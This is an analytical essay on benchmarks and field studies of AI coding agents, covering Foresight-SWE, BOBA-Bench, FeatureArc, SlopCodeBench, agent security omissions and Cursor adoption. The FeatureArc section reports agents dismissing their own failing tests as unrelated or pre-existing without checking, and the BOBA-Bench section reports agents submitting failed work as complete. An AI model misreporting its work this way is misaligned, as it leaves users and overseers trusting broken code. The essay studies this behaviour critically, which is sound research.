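Merge decisions in live projects are a poor measure of quality because reviewers know who submitted the code. *Merged, Not Measured* cites an analysis of 659,501 pull requests that found an author's ties to the project raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. Many rejections also have little to do with the code. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) examined 306 rejected fixes by agents and found no clear reason for 151 of the rejections. Another 53 had closed automatically after inactivity.

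METR hid the authors' names, but it concedes that the maintainers could have recognised an old patch from their own project or noticed habits typical of AI code. A stricter version could work like this:

1. Choose tasks without a public fix, and have programmers who know the project solve them afresh. Reviewers then can't recognise the human patches, and models can't have memorised them.
2. Give people and agents the same instructions and the same number of review rounds, and keep the first drafts as well as the final versions.
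3. Remove names, commit messages and leftover debugging files. Record any formatting errors, then run the project's formatter on every patch.
4. Put the patches in random order and spread the solutions to any one task over several sessions. METR did the latter and found no sign that seeing a task again made maintainers stricter or more lenient.
5. Have two people review at least some of the patches independently, to measure how often they disagree.
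6. After each decision, ask the reviewer to guess whether a person or an agent wrote the patch, and what gave it away.

With equal numbers of human and agent patches, random guessing would be right half the time. A much higher rate means that reviewers can often tell which patches came from agents, so prejudice could affect their decisions. But the rate would also be high if agents wrote worse patches and reviewers guessed "agent" whenever a patch was bad. The reasons reviewers give for their guesses help distinguish these explanations. A guess based on the style of the comments suggests that the style revealed the author, while one based on a missing error check may only reflect the quality of the work.

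## Foresight-SWE: defects that the task description does not mention

A patch can pass its tests and a maintainer's review and still contain a defect that nobody notices for weeks. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, turned 212 such cases from open-source projects into a benchmark called Foresight-SWE. The agent gets the original task with no mention of the defect, and hidden tests check whether it completes the task and whether it avoids the defect. Eleven models completed 60.7% of the tasks on average, but completed the task and avoided the defect in only 14.8%.

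### A marker file that conda doesn't create

The paper opens with a case from Pytest, a tool that searches a project's folders for Python tests and runs them. Pytest should skip virtual environments, the folders that hold a project's installed packages, because those packages often include their own tests. A contributor changed Pytest to recognise these folders by the standard marker file that Python puts in them. The change passed review and the maintainers merged it. By day 23, users had reported that Pytest was collecting tests from their installed packages. They used conda, a popular environment manager that doesn't create the marker file. A second PR fixed the problem on day 25.

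According to a maintainer's note on GitHub in *explicitly detect conda envs* (2024), the old code recognised conda environments only by accident, because it looked for more files than it needed to. The tidier version no longer recognised them. The agent couldn't learn this from a request to use the standard marker, but it could find out by checking which environments the old code recognised.

The test is simple once someone knows about the problem. Debian's published copy of Pytest's tests includes one case that puts Python's marker, `pyvenv.cfg`, in a folder and another that uses conda's marker, `conda-meta/history`. Each case adds a test file that Pytest must ignore by default. A patch that looks only for Python's marker passes the first case and fails the second.

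### From 11,609 pairs of pull requests to 212 tasks

Every task in the benchmark needs an original PR and a later repair PR. For some pairs, a maintainer identified the original PR by writing something like "introduced in" followed by its number. For the rest, Patel and colleagues found repairs through changelogs, bug trackers and security advisories. They then used SZZ, a standard method that traces the lines a repair deleted or rewrote back to the change that introduced them. More than 90% of the pairs depend on SZZ.

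| Step | Pairs left |
| --- | --- |
| Find candidates in 35 repositories | 11,609 |
| Keep pairs from 2021 to 2026 in which both PRs change tests and language models judge that the original PR caused a foreseeable defect | 2,262 |
| Rebuild the old versions and check that the tests fail and pass when they should | 815 |
| Write a task description that neither reveals the defect nor forces the agent to create it | 492 |
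| Draw a stratified sample | 212 |

The language-model judges removed repairs that were new features or refactoring. They also removed cases where maintainers had changed their minds, since no programmer could foresee that. The check on descriptions matters because the original PR's text may prescribe the flawed approach, and an agent that followed it would reproduce the bug.

SZZ often identifies the wrong PR as the cause of a defect. Patel and colleagues tested it on 376 repairs for which a maintainer had identified the PR that caused the defect. It gave an answer for 262, of which 90 (34%) were wrong. The judges then removed 77 of the 90 wrong answers and 18 of the 172 right ones, so 7.8% of the remaining pairs were wrong. A co-author who hadn't helped build the benchmark checked a tenth of the instances and agreed with 90.9% of them. Errors at that rate are too rare to explain the low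 scores.

SZZ returned no result for the other 114 repairs. It can't trace a repair that only adds lines, because there is no older line to follow back. Repairs for a missing timeout or error handler often only add lines, so Foresight-SWE probably contains fewer plain omissions than real projects do.

### How the tests of both pull requests grade one patch

The agent works on the codebase as it was before the original PR. The benchmark then runs three sets of hidden tests on the finished patch: 4,307 tests for the requested change, 301,659 regression tests and 958 tests from the repair PRs, counted across all 212 tasks. The main measure is

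foresight resolve rate = tasks in which the patch passes all three sets / all tasks.

Patel and colleagues also report the average share of the repair tests that each model passes, but this average can be misleading because a patch that changes nothing may pass the repair tests where the original PR broke something that used to work. This probably explains why Qwen3.5-27B, which completed only 18.4% of the tasks, passed a slightly larger share of the repair tests than GPT-5.6 Sol (26.0% against 24.0%). The foresight resolve rate avoids this problem because the agent must also complete the task.

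| Model | Completes the task | Completes it and avoids the defect | Repairs the defect when told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% | 24.5% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 92.0% | 20.8% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 58.5% | 18.9% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 18.4% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9% | 17.0% | 86.3% |
| Average of all eleven models | 60.7% | 14.8% | not tested |

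When an agent completed a task, the defect was still there about three times in four. Claude Opus 5 did best, but it led Qwen3.8 Flash Next by only eight tasks, which could be chance. The ranking also partly reflects differences between harnesses, because the Anthropic models ran in Claude Code, the OpenAI models in Codex and the others in the simpler mini-swe-agent.

In 129 of the 212 cases, the defect gives a wrong result without any error message. The average foresight resolve rate was 12.5% for these silent defects and 18.5% for defects that raise an error. It was also about five percentage points lower for serious defects than for minor ones. These findings aren't independent, since some defects are graded as serious partly because they are silent.

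One silent trap caught all eleven models. The task was to change the order of two steps in a library that builds a class from a list of fields. A user can supply a function that alters the list first. In simplified form, the obvious solution looks like this:

```
fields = user_function(fields)     # may return a generator
check_order(fields)                # reads every field
build_class(fields)                # nothing is left to read
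```

A Python generator produces its values only once. Checking the order uses them up, so the next step finds no values. Before the steps were reordered, the program read the generator only once. The fix is a single change, `fields = tuple(user_function(fields))`, which stores the values so the program can read them again.

A language model estimated that 125 of the 212 repairs would take a developer less than 15 minutes. Even on those, the average foresight resolve rate was 18.3%, and on the 35 repairs estimated to take over an hour it was 2.1%.

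### Recognising the defect or repairing it

Patel and colleagues also gave five of the models a description of the defect and asked for a repair. The models succeeded in 91.2% of cases, compared with an average foresight resolve rate of 19.9% for the same five. Patel and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is recognising the defect. Mahmud and colleagues found much the same for crash safety, which strong models could usually add once the omission had been identified.

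The conclusion seems right, but the two percentages exaggerate the gap because they come from different jobs. In the repair test, the agent started from the codebase just before the repair PR, so a human had already built the feature. In the main test, it had to build the feature as well. Suppose Opus 5, told about the defect in advance, completed the original task as often as before and avoided the defect as often as it repaired it. It would then succeed in about

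0.778 × 0.915 = 71%

of the tasks. This assumes that the two are independent. The gap to explain would then be 71% against 24.5%, not 91.5% against 24.5%.

Some of the tasks may also be impossible. The repair PR came a median of 88 days after the original, and its tests might rely on other code that the project added in between. The researchers confirmed that the repair tests fail on the original human version, but a test that needs later code would fail there too. They could check for impossible tasks by applying the human repair to the original PR and running all three sets of tests. The paper describes no such check, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

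### Asking for foresight, and asking for a review

The agents might have scored low only because they weren't trying to look beyond the request. Patel and colleagues tested this on three models by adding instructions to the task. They asked the agent to forecast edge cases from the codebase before starting, during the work and before submitting. They also asked it to look at how other code calls the part it was changing and what neighbouring code already handles, and to stay within the scope of the request.

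In another condition, the agent got the normal request and then reviewed its own finished patch with the review command built into Claude Code or Codex. The last condition combined the two. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks out of 212:

| Model and condition | Fails the task | Completes it with the defect | Completes it without the defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, normal request | 47 | 113 | 52 |
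| Asked for foresight | 52 | 91 | 69 |
| Self-review | 67 | 69 | 76 |
| Both | 75 | 61 | 76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, normal request | 33 | 140 | 39 |
| Asked for foresight | 37 | 108 | 67 |
| Self-review | 64 | 97 | 51 |
| Both | 63 | 80 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, normal request | 85 | 91 | 36 |
| Asked for foresight | 117 | 66 | 29 |
| Self-review | 91 | 82 | 39 |
| Both | 122 | 60 | 30 |

Asking for foresight raised the foresight resolve rate by 13.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.0 for Opus 5, and each model completed only four or five fewer tasks. Self-review raised Opus 5's rate more, by 11.3 points, but the model completed 20 fewer tasks. The paper's introduction attributes the 11.3 points to "proactive prompting" and adds that popular code review skills didn't raise the rate. The results table contradicts the first statement, and it also contradicts the second unless that refers to an experiment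 the paper doesn't report.

Neither method clearly helped Sonnet 5. Its changes in the last column are small enough to be chance, but it completed 32 fewer tasks when asked for foresight, a drop too large to dismiss. An instruction that helps one model can therefore make another model from the same company perform worse.

A case from aiohttp, a Python library for web requests, shows how asking a model for foresight can lead it to fail the original task. The original pull request stopped cancelled requests from releasing an encrypted connection too early, but it also blurred the difference between releasing a connection for reuse and closing it. Given the normal request, Opus 5 took the human author's approach and created the same defect. When asked for foresight, it kept the two operations separate, as the later repair did, but it also tidied up other code, and its solution failed the original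 task's tests.

With self-review, Opus 5 failed 20 more tasks than without it but left the hidden defect in 44 fewer. That trade is worthwhile if the project's existing tests would expose the 20 extra failures before the merge, because the hidden defects took months to surface in the real projects. But some of the failures may show up only in the benchmark's hidden tests for the new behaviour, which no user would have. The paper doesn't separate these from the failures that existing tests would catch.

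The foresight resolve rate also doesn't penalize needless defensive code, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge. An agent could avoid more of the known defects by checking every input, even for things that can't happen, but this would make the code harder to read. Some of the gain from the added instructions might come from such checks. Counting the extra lines would give a first indication of whether it does, and the blind review by maintainers described in the previous section would give a better one.

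### Every task is one where a human failed

The main objection to comparing agents with people on this benchmark is how the tasks were chosen. Each task was included because its human author created a defect and the reviewers missed it. The human authors would therefore score exactly 0%, so the agents' higher score of 14.8% doesn't show whether agents or people are more careful.

Suppose an agent and a human programmer each leave a defect in 100 of 1,000 tasks. On a benchmark built from the human's 100 failures, the agent would score about 90% if their mistakes are unrelated and zero if they fail on exactly the same tasks, even though the two are equally careful in both cases. The benchmark would also leave out every task in which only the agent would have left a defect.

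*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) shows how much this kind of selection can affect a score, in this case when the selected failures are the agents' own. ("Vibe coding" means building software by making requests to an agent, usually without reading much of the code.) The researchers reran requests where an agent had introduced a security hole, using various harnesses, models and prompts. The hole came back in only 434 of 1,680 runs, or 25.8%. If programmers are similarly inconsistent, a second human given the Foresight-SWE tasks would avoid many of the defects that the first one created.

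The projects are popular, so a model may have seen the original PR in training and may reproduce its defect along with its solution. Patel and colleagues argue that contamination isn't a problem, because the scores are low and a model that remembered the repair would score higher. But a model that remembered only the original PR would score lower than it would on new code.

A fair comparison would start with merged PRs from both groups and count how many later need a repair. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) uses this design, with people and a language model checking the candidate repairs. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) starts from bug fixes by humans and checks who made the previous change to the same file. Claude Code had made that change 0.33 times as often as its share of the project's changes would predict. The figure was 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider, two other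 coding agents.

Those ratios favour the agents, but they count only repairs by humans. A user who finds a bug in an agent's code may well ask the agent to fix it, and the ratios would leave out that repair. Agents may also work more on new or little-used files, where people find fewer bugs. The bug comparison by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues uses SZZ, so it too would miss repairs that only add lines.

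Foresight-SWE shows that, in real projects, current agents often complete a task but leave a defect that the task's tests don't catch, and that they can usually repair the defect once someone points it out. Passing those tests is therefore weak evidence that the surrounding behaviour still works. The benchmark gives the agent one task at a time, so it doesn't measure how such defects build up over a series of requests.

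### Security protections that nobody asked for

Some omissions cause no problems until someone attacks the system. A login page works just as well without a rate limit, which restricts how often someone can try to log in. But without one, an attacker who tries 20 passwords a second can get through a list of 10,000 common passwords in about eight minutes. With a limit of five attempts a minute, the same list takes about 33 hours.

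Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, asked Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 to build a web application through six requests. The requests covered accounts, file uploads, search, administration, messages from an outside service and production settings. They specified the features and left most security choices open. Each agent built the application three times in each of two web frameworks, FastAPI and Next.js, which makes 12 sessions. Ong and Vikati then ran 33 tests against the running applications. Eight of these tested protections that the requests hadn't mentioned:

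| Unrequested protection | Sessions that had it |
| --- | --- |
| Uploaded file names can't reach other folders | 12 of 12 |
| Login errors don't reveal who has an account | 12 of 12 |
| Search handles a negative page number | 12 of 12 |
| Registration rejects a one-character password | 3 of 12 |
| Repeated failed logins trigger a limit | 0 of 12 |
| Responses carry each of three security headers | 0 of 12 |

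Security headers are instructions to the browser, such as a ban on showing the page inside another site. The agents passed about 40% of these eight tests, but that percentage depends on how one counts, because three of the tests are for headers and a single omission causes three failures. The table is more informative than the percentage, since it shows that the agents always included some protections and never included others.

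The sixth request said that the application was going into production, so the agents couldn't have taken it for a throwaway prototype. They still added no rate limit, and on FastAPI they left the automatically generated description of the whole API open to anyone.

The agents also missed some protections that the task did request. They met 92–96% of the stated requirements on FastAPI but only 73–75% on Next.js. FastAPI's built-in features accounted for about half of that gap. On Next.js, Claude Code's upload page accepted program files in two of three sessions, although the request allowed only CSV and JSON. Four common scanners that check code and packages without running the application found no problems in any session.

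Ong and Vikati caution that a programmer might leave out the rate limit on purpose, because many companies limit logins at a gateway in front of the application. The study is also small and has no human comparison group. A contractor given the same six requests might have left out the same things.

A test by DryRun Security found something less excusable than a missing rate limit. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes how Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini each built a web application and a browser game from ordinary product descriptions. The agents wrote a rate limiter in every codebase, and none of them connected it to the application. In outline, the code looked like this:

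```
login_limiter = rate_limit(max = 5, per = "minute")

on POST "/login": check_password(request)     # never uses login_limiter
```

The code contains a rate limiter that does nothing. Searching the code for a rate limiter would not reveal this fault, but twenty failed logins in a row would. The game had a similar fault, because all three agents wrote a working login check for ordinary requests but did not apply it to the permanent connection that carries the live game.

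DryRun also found that more than one agent wrote code with no way to revoke refresh tokens. A refresh token keeps a user logged in by letting a program obtain new login tokens without the password. A thief who copies such a token can keep using the account until the token expires. No test of normal use would reveal this, because logging in and staying logged in both work.

DryRun reports at least one vulnerability in 26 of the 30 PRs (87%). The company sells code security reviews and found these vulnerabilities with its own tool, and the article mentions no outside check of the findings or comparison with human programmers. This makes the 87% figure less convincing than the finding that the rate limiter was unconnected, which anyone with the code could quickly confirm.

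## BOBA-Bench: twenty requests in a row with no outside check

Foresight-SWE gives an agent only one task. Developers usually make further requests, and the agent then builds on its earlier work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measures how agents perform over 20 requests in a row when nobody checks the work in between. The ten agents tested completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of their 20-request chains ended with code that passed all the tests.

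### How a chain works

BOBA-Bench has 280 chains from 140 open-source Python projects. To make a chain, Cuadron and Gupta took a stretch of a project's history and divided it into 20 changes, each of which altered both the code and the tests. For each change, a language model read the developers' new tests and wrote a description of the behaviour the tests required. The median description has 493 words, and the developers' median change touched 73 lines outside the tests.

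The agent starts with the project as it was before the first change. It receives one description, edits the code, runs any tests it likes and submits when it considers the request done. A separate program then runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, but the agent never sees the results. The next request opens a new conversation on the same code, so the agent has no memory of the previous requests, and it isn't told that it is working on a chain.

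A silent miss is work that an agent submits as complete even though it fails the hidden tests for that request. An agent can also complete a request but cause a regression. The chain continues in both cases. Each model attempted every chain eight times.

### Three success rates that look contradictory

The paper gives 95% for requests taken one at a time, 66–84% for requests inside a chain and 51% for whole chains. These figures count different things:

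| What counts as a success | Average of ten models | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A request made while everything before it still works | 95% | 94–97% |
| A request inside a chain, after which all tests so far pass | 74% | 66–84% |
| A chain whose final code passes every test | 51% | 39–67% |
| A chain with no miss and no regression at any point | 40% | 28–56% |

The first row is based on the rate at which chains failed for the first time. In a separate experiment, the agents started from the developers' own code, and the average was almost the same (94.5%).

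The drop from 95% to 74% makes the agents look worse than they were, because the benchmark counts a request as incomplete if any test from an earlier request is still failing. If an agent gets request 11 wrong, never repairs it and does everything else right, requests 11 to 20 all count as incomplete, and the agent scores 50% for a single mistake. Across the ten models, about 26% of requests were incomplete, but only 8.6% produced a new failure. So in roughly two-thirds of the incomplete requests, the only failures were left over from earlier requests.

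More chains end well (51%) than stay clean throughout (40%), because agents sometimes repair a failure by accident or while working on something related. Depending on the model, only 14–33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again.

### What compounding explains

If an agent fails each request with probability h, and the failures are independent, then

share of chains without a failure = (1 − h)^20.

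An agent that fails 3% of requests would keep 0.97^20 = 54% of its chains clean, and one that fails 6% would keep 0.94^20 = 29%. These are close to the best and worst models' actual results, 56% and 28%. To keep 90% of chains clean, an agent could fail only about one request in 190.

Cuadron and Gupta calculated h from the same chains, so the close fit shows only that the failure rate stays fairly steady from the first request to the last. But for Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten, the rate of first failures rose from 1.9% of requests in the first quarter of the chain to 3.5% in the last.

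The fall from 95% to 51% also doesn't prove that one mistake leads to others. An agent that failed 5% of requests, never repaired anything and was never affected by its earlier mistakes would finish 0.95^20 = 36% of its chains, fewer than the real agents did. Finding out whether mistakes spread requires comparing the same kind of request on sound and broken code.

### Who wrote the code, and whether anyone had checked it

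Later requests might fail because the code agents write is hard to extend or because it contains a mistake nobody noticed. Cuadron and Gupta tested these explanations separately.

To test the first, they had each agent build the first 4, 9 or 14 requests of a chain, retrying until every request passed its hidden tests. The agent then attempted the next request eight times on its own verified code and eight times on the developers' code. Across eleven models, the success rate averaged one percentage point lower on the agents' code. The largest drop was 3.6 points, and some models did slightly better on their own code. The comparison leaves out the hardest projects, because in 40 to 64 of the 140 projects, depending on the model, the agent never produced verified code to start from.

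For the second explanation, they let agents continue after a silent miss and counted how often the next request failed its own new tests. Over five models, the average failure rate was 27%, compared with 9% after verified work. Part of that gap arises because hard requests tend to come together, so the requests after a miss are harder than average. To correct for this, three of the models attempted the same requests again from the developers' code:

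| Share of next requests that fail their own tests | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the agent's own verified work | 3.8% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| After a silent miss | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| The same requests as in the row above, on the developers' code | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |

The difference between the last two rows, 9 to 19 points, is the better estimate of the damage. The direction is the same for all three models, but the sizes are uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5 includes zero, and Fable 5 and Kimi K3 ran with a different reasoning setting on the developers' code.

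I think the evidence is good that unnoticed mistakes make later failures more likely, but the paper hasn't established why. If later requests failed only because the new code relied on the broken part, the damage should shrink when the next request touches different code. For those requests the gaps were 26, 21 and 14 points, no smaller overall, although the intervals are very wide. One possibility is that an agent that misread a request also left behind names or conventions that mislead it later.

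### Why the agents' own tests don't catch the mistakes

The agents ran a test command in 97% of requests, and 59% of the silent misses came after a run in which all local tests passed. Submissions with such a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Those figures imply a failure rate of about 9% for submissions without a passing run, so passing the local tests barely predicted whether a submission would pass the hidden ones.

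Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREARC*, found the same weakness using a different kind of benchmark. FeatureArc has 73 tasks in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. Each task develops one feature over two to ten stages, such as starting a job, then waiting for its result, then accepting files as input. The agent works in a single session and can remember what it did earlier, but it still never sees the results of the hidden tests.

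Ten agents passed 62.7% of first stages and completed 28.5% of whole features. The first-stage rate is much lower than in BOBA-Bench, probably because the stages are bigger, with a median of 426 changed source lines in the developers' version. Almost three-quarters of all stages ended with the agent's own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. The pass rate on those hidden tests was 50.4% across all stages and 45.2% for stages where the agent's last test run had failed.

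The result of the previous stage was much more informative. Agents passed the hidden tests for new behaviour in 70.2% of stages that followed a success and 22.6% of stages that followed a failure. When Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, the gap was nearly as large (72.6% and 29.0%). The gap is wider than in BOBA-Bench because each stage extends the same feature, whereas only about 29% of BOBA-Bench requests use something that the request just before them introduced.

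In 94.9% of the stages after a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents also tested about as much after a failure as they did otherwise, as one would expect if they didn't know anything was wrong. For Claude Opus 5.5, testing took up 15.0% of tool calls in one case and 15.3% in the other. When agents did notice an earlier error, they repaired it in 34 of 50 cases.

Agents also tended to explain away failing tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or older than it. The agent had run the test on the code from before the stage in only 23 of those 321, although that would have settled the question with one command.

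The mismatch seems to come mainly from the agent missing requirements in the descriptions, not from unfair hidden tests. Wang and colleagues sampled 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every stated criterion and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, the missed requirement was written out in a description the agent had received. In another 12, it followed from the descriptions, and in the remaining 14, it followed only from the existing code. Typically, the agent's code and its test contain the same misreading.

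Language models produced most of the annotations behind these findings. One of them, Tencent's own Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also among the agents tested. One of the researchers labelled 180 stages without seeing the models' labels, and agreed with them in 56 of 60 cases on whether the agent had noticed an earlier error.

### Agents as reviewers of finished work

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether a second agent could catch the mistakes an agent misses in its own work. They gave each of the ten models 2,180 finished pieces of work to accept or reject. Half were wrong, and each wrong one had a correct counterpart from the same model for the same request. The reviewers could run the code and write tests, but they didn't know who had written it. They were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

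Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, accepted 77% of the wrong work and rejected 8% of the correct work. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40% of the wrong work but rejected 58% of the correct work. The three OpenAI models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong work but only 37–52% of the other models'. Model names were hidden, so the likely reason is that a model misreads a description the same way when it does the work and when it reviews it.

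Even the best reviewer, Opus 5.5, would be of limited use in a real chain, where most submissions are correct. If 86 of 1,000 submissions were wrong, the rate at which new failures appeared in the chains, it would catch about 20 of them and reject about 71 correct ones.

The errors were hard to catch, however, because the agent that made them had believed its work was finished, and the work had usually passed that agent's tests. A reviewer would probably do better on careless first drafts. The result also doesn't cover reviews that look for untidy code or missing tests, which don't depend on guessing what a hidden test expects.

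### What one message achieves

Cuadron and Gupta then added a minimal outside check. After each failed request, the agent was told only that verification had failed and had one chance to fix its work. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points across the ten models, and for three of them it could be due to chance.

The repairs also broke some tests, and the share of chains with a regression rose by 3 to 9 points. An agent that knows only that something is wrong may change code that was right. The repairs added 47 to 294 model calls per chain to a median of 182 to 739.

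In experiments with five models, the message led agents to repair 29–45% of silent misses. The paper's introduction gives a lower range, a tenth to a third, which may refer to the main runs, where every request opened a new conversation. After a repair, the next request failed no more often than after verified work, though the mistakes an agent can repair with so little help are probably the milder ones. Opening a new conversation on the same broken code without the message did not help, so the repairs depended on the information in the message.

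Repeating the message had diminishing returns. With up to eight rounds, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 went from repairing 30% of their misses to 54–59%, and no round after the fourth added more than three percentage points. Naming the failing tests once repaired as many misses as about three rounds of bare rejection, which supports using tools that report where a fault is.

The 59% comes from runs in which the message was always right, because it was based on the hidden tests. A person trying out each feature would catch some failures and miss others, including defects like those in Foresight-SWE that surface months later. Occasional false alarms did little harm. When the researchers randomly rejected one in ten correct submissions, completion fell by at most two points, but rejecting half of them lost most of the gain. As a reviewer, GPT-6 Astra rejected more than half of the correct work, so it could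 not simply replace the hidden tests as the source of the message.

### Repetition and tangled functions in SlopCodeBench

Hidden tests can't show whether code becomes harder for people to read and change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this as agents extended programs they had written from scratch. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total, each adding requirements to the same program. In one problem, the agent writes a search tool for Python code and later adds support for other languages, patterns that match code structure, and automatic fixes. As in BOBA-Bench, every checkpoint starts a new conversation and the agent can't see the tests.

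The researchers track two measures. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function gets a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, roughly the number of decisions plus one. Erosion is the total weight of functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the total weight of all functions.

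Suppose a program has four functions, each with 16 lines and a complexity of 5. Each weighs 5 × √16 = 20, and erosion is zero. An agent adds a feature by putting more branches into one of them, which grows to 64 lines and a complexity of 15. That function now weighs 15 × √64 = 120 out of a total of 180, so erosion is 67%. If the agent had put the feature into new functions with a complexity of 10 or less, erosion would have stayed at zero.

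Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. Seven command-line options each got their own nearly identical pair of branches, where one shared helper function would have been enough. Verbosity grew almost entirely because duplication rose by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns stayed about the same.

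Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python repositories. Average erosion was 0.34 in the repositories and 0.68 in the agents' code, and average verbosity was 0.19 and 0.44, respectively. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the repositories. I don't think this is a fair comparison of agents and people. The agents wrote new programs under an instruction that asked only for a solution, while the repositories are projects that people chose to publish and maintain. The 137 patterns come partly from wasteful code the researchers had seen agents write, so they may not cover habits that are typical of humans. The paper also compares growth per checkpoint, which adds a whole feature, with growth per commit, which may change one line.

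Instructions improved the code from the start but mostly did not stop the decline. When GPT-5.5 was given a list of bad habits to avoid, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. However, the share of checkpoints at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8%, the best result of any model, to 9.2%. That difference of 11 checkpoints could be chance, but the instruction didn't improve two other models' test results either.

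It is unclear whether the tangled code made later requests fail. Average cost per checkpoint more than doubled from the first to the last, and the pass rate on tests of error behaviour fell from 80% to 62%. But later checkpoints are also harder, and the benchmark doesn't compare the results with those from clean code at the same point. BOBA-Bench includes such a comparison, and there the agents' verified code was almost as good to build on as the developers' code. Perhaps 14 requests on top of a human project are too few for the mess to matter, or it matters more to human readers than to agents.

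### How far the BOBA-Bench results carry over

The projects are all in Python and are small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start of the first chain. Larger codebases could be harder, because an agent can't read everything before it edits, or easier, because they tend to have better tests.

Language models wrote the descriptions from the hidden tests, and no human has reviewed them yet. Three models had to rate each description as sufficient. Another model later re-examined the doubtful failures and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests to a test that was stricter than the description or contradicted it. If one in six first failures were unfair in this way, the share of clean chains would rise from about 40% to 46%. These attributions are uncertain, since two model judges agreed on the exact cause only 55% of the time in an earlier check.

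All the main results come from mini-swe-agent, a simple harness. On 58 of the chains, Cuadron and Gupta also ran four models in Codex CLI, the OpenHands SDK and a harness called pi. No combination completed more chains than mini-swe-agent, and one completed 29 points fewer. They did not test Claude Code, or the project notes and automatic checks that many teams add to their harnesses.

The missing memory probably explains some of the regressions. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to extend a set of decorators (Python functions that wrap other functions to change their behaviour) that it had added in the previous request. It searched the project's history for older uses to preserve, found that the decorators were new and concluded that it was free to redesign them. The redesign broke two of the tests from the previous request. But memory doesn't solve the larger problem, since the FeatureArc agents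 kept their whole session and still overlooked nearly all of their earlier errors.

BOBA-Bench keeps the developers' tests hidden even after each request is finished, which may be a more important difference from ordinary development. In a real project, those tests would join the test suite, and the agent could run them. In the benchmark, the agent also has instructions not to modify tests, which may discourage it from saving its own. In about 89% of the regressions that broke an existing test, the broken test belonged to an earlier request in the same chain.

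In a side experiment, Cuadron and Gupta left the earlier tests in the project. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, success on the next request rose by four to five percentage points, which would be enough to cut a failure rate of 6.5% to about 2%. If that gain held over 20 requests, the share of chains with no failures would rise from 26% (0.935^20) to 67% (0.98^20). This is a generous estimate of what regression protection is worth, because some of the gain came from names and conventions that the agent could copy from the tests.

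Finally, nobody knows how well people would do on this benchmark. The developers' own changes pass every test because the tests were written for those changes. A fair comparison would give programmers the same 20 descriptions and withhold the verdicts. It would also let the agents keep notes, since people remember what they did yesterday. Programmers, too, misread requirements and write tests that share the misreading. If they failed 5% of requests, they would finish only about a third of their chains without a mistake.

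## Speed, rework and outages in projects that adopted agents

Field studies, unlike BOBA-Bench, follow agents in working projects, where reviewers, existing tests and users can all expose mistakes. Their results seem to disagree, in large part because they counted different things. Open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor ended up with more warnings and more complicated code. At a company that doubled its output of pull requests, the share of reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) did not rise. A 90-day follow-up of merged pull requests found that agents differed more from each other than from people on several measures.

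### Cursor in 806 open-source projects

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, which has a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. A plain before-and-after comparison would credit Cursor with anything else that changed in the same months, so they used a method called difference-in-differences:

1. Date each adoption by the first commit that touches a Cursor configuration file. Most fell between August 2024 and March 2025.
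2. Match each adopting project with up to three others in the same programming language that had a similar age, size of community and pattern of activity over the previous six months.
3. Use all the months without Cursor, from both groups, to predict how each adopting project would have developed without it.
4. Subtract the prediction from what happened.

Suppose an adopting project goes from 200 warnings to 312, while its matched projects go from 200 to 240. The adopting project's warnings rise 56%, but the estimated effect of Cursor is a 30% increase, because 312 is 30% more than 240.

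| Monthly outcome | Average change after adoption |
| --- | --- |
| Commits | +3% (could be chance) |
| Lines added | +29% |
| Warnings from a code scanner | +30% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (could be chance) |
| Cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow | +42% |

Projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but this gain in speed was gone after the second month, while the extra warnings and complexity remained.

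The 30% is a rise in the total number of warnings, and larger codebases have more of them. Once He, Miller and colleagues controlled for size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. So Cursor mostly helped people produce more code with the usual share of warnings, but the code was somewhat harder to follow. This fits the decline that SlopCodeBench measured as agents extended their own programs.

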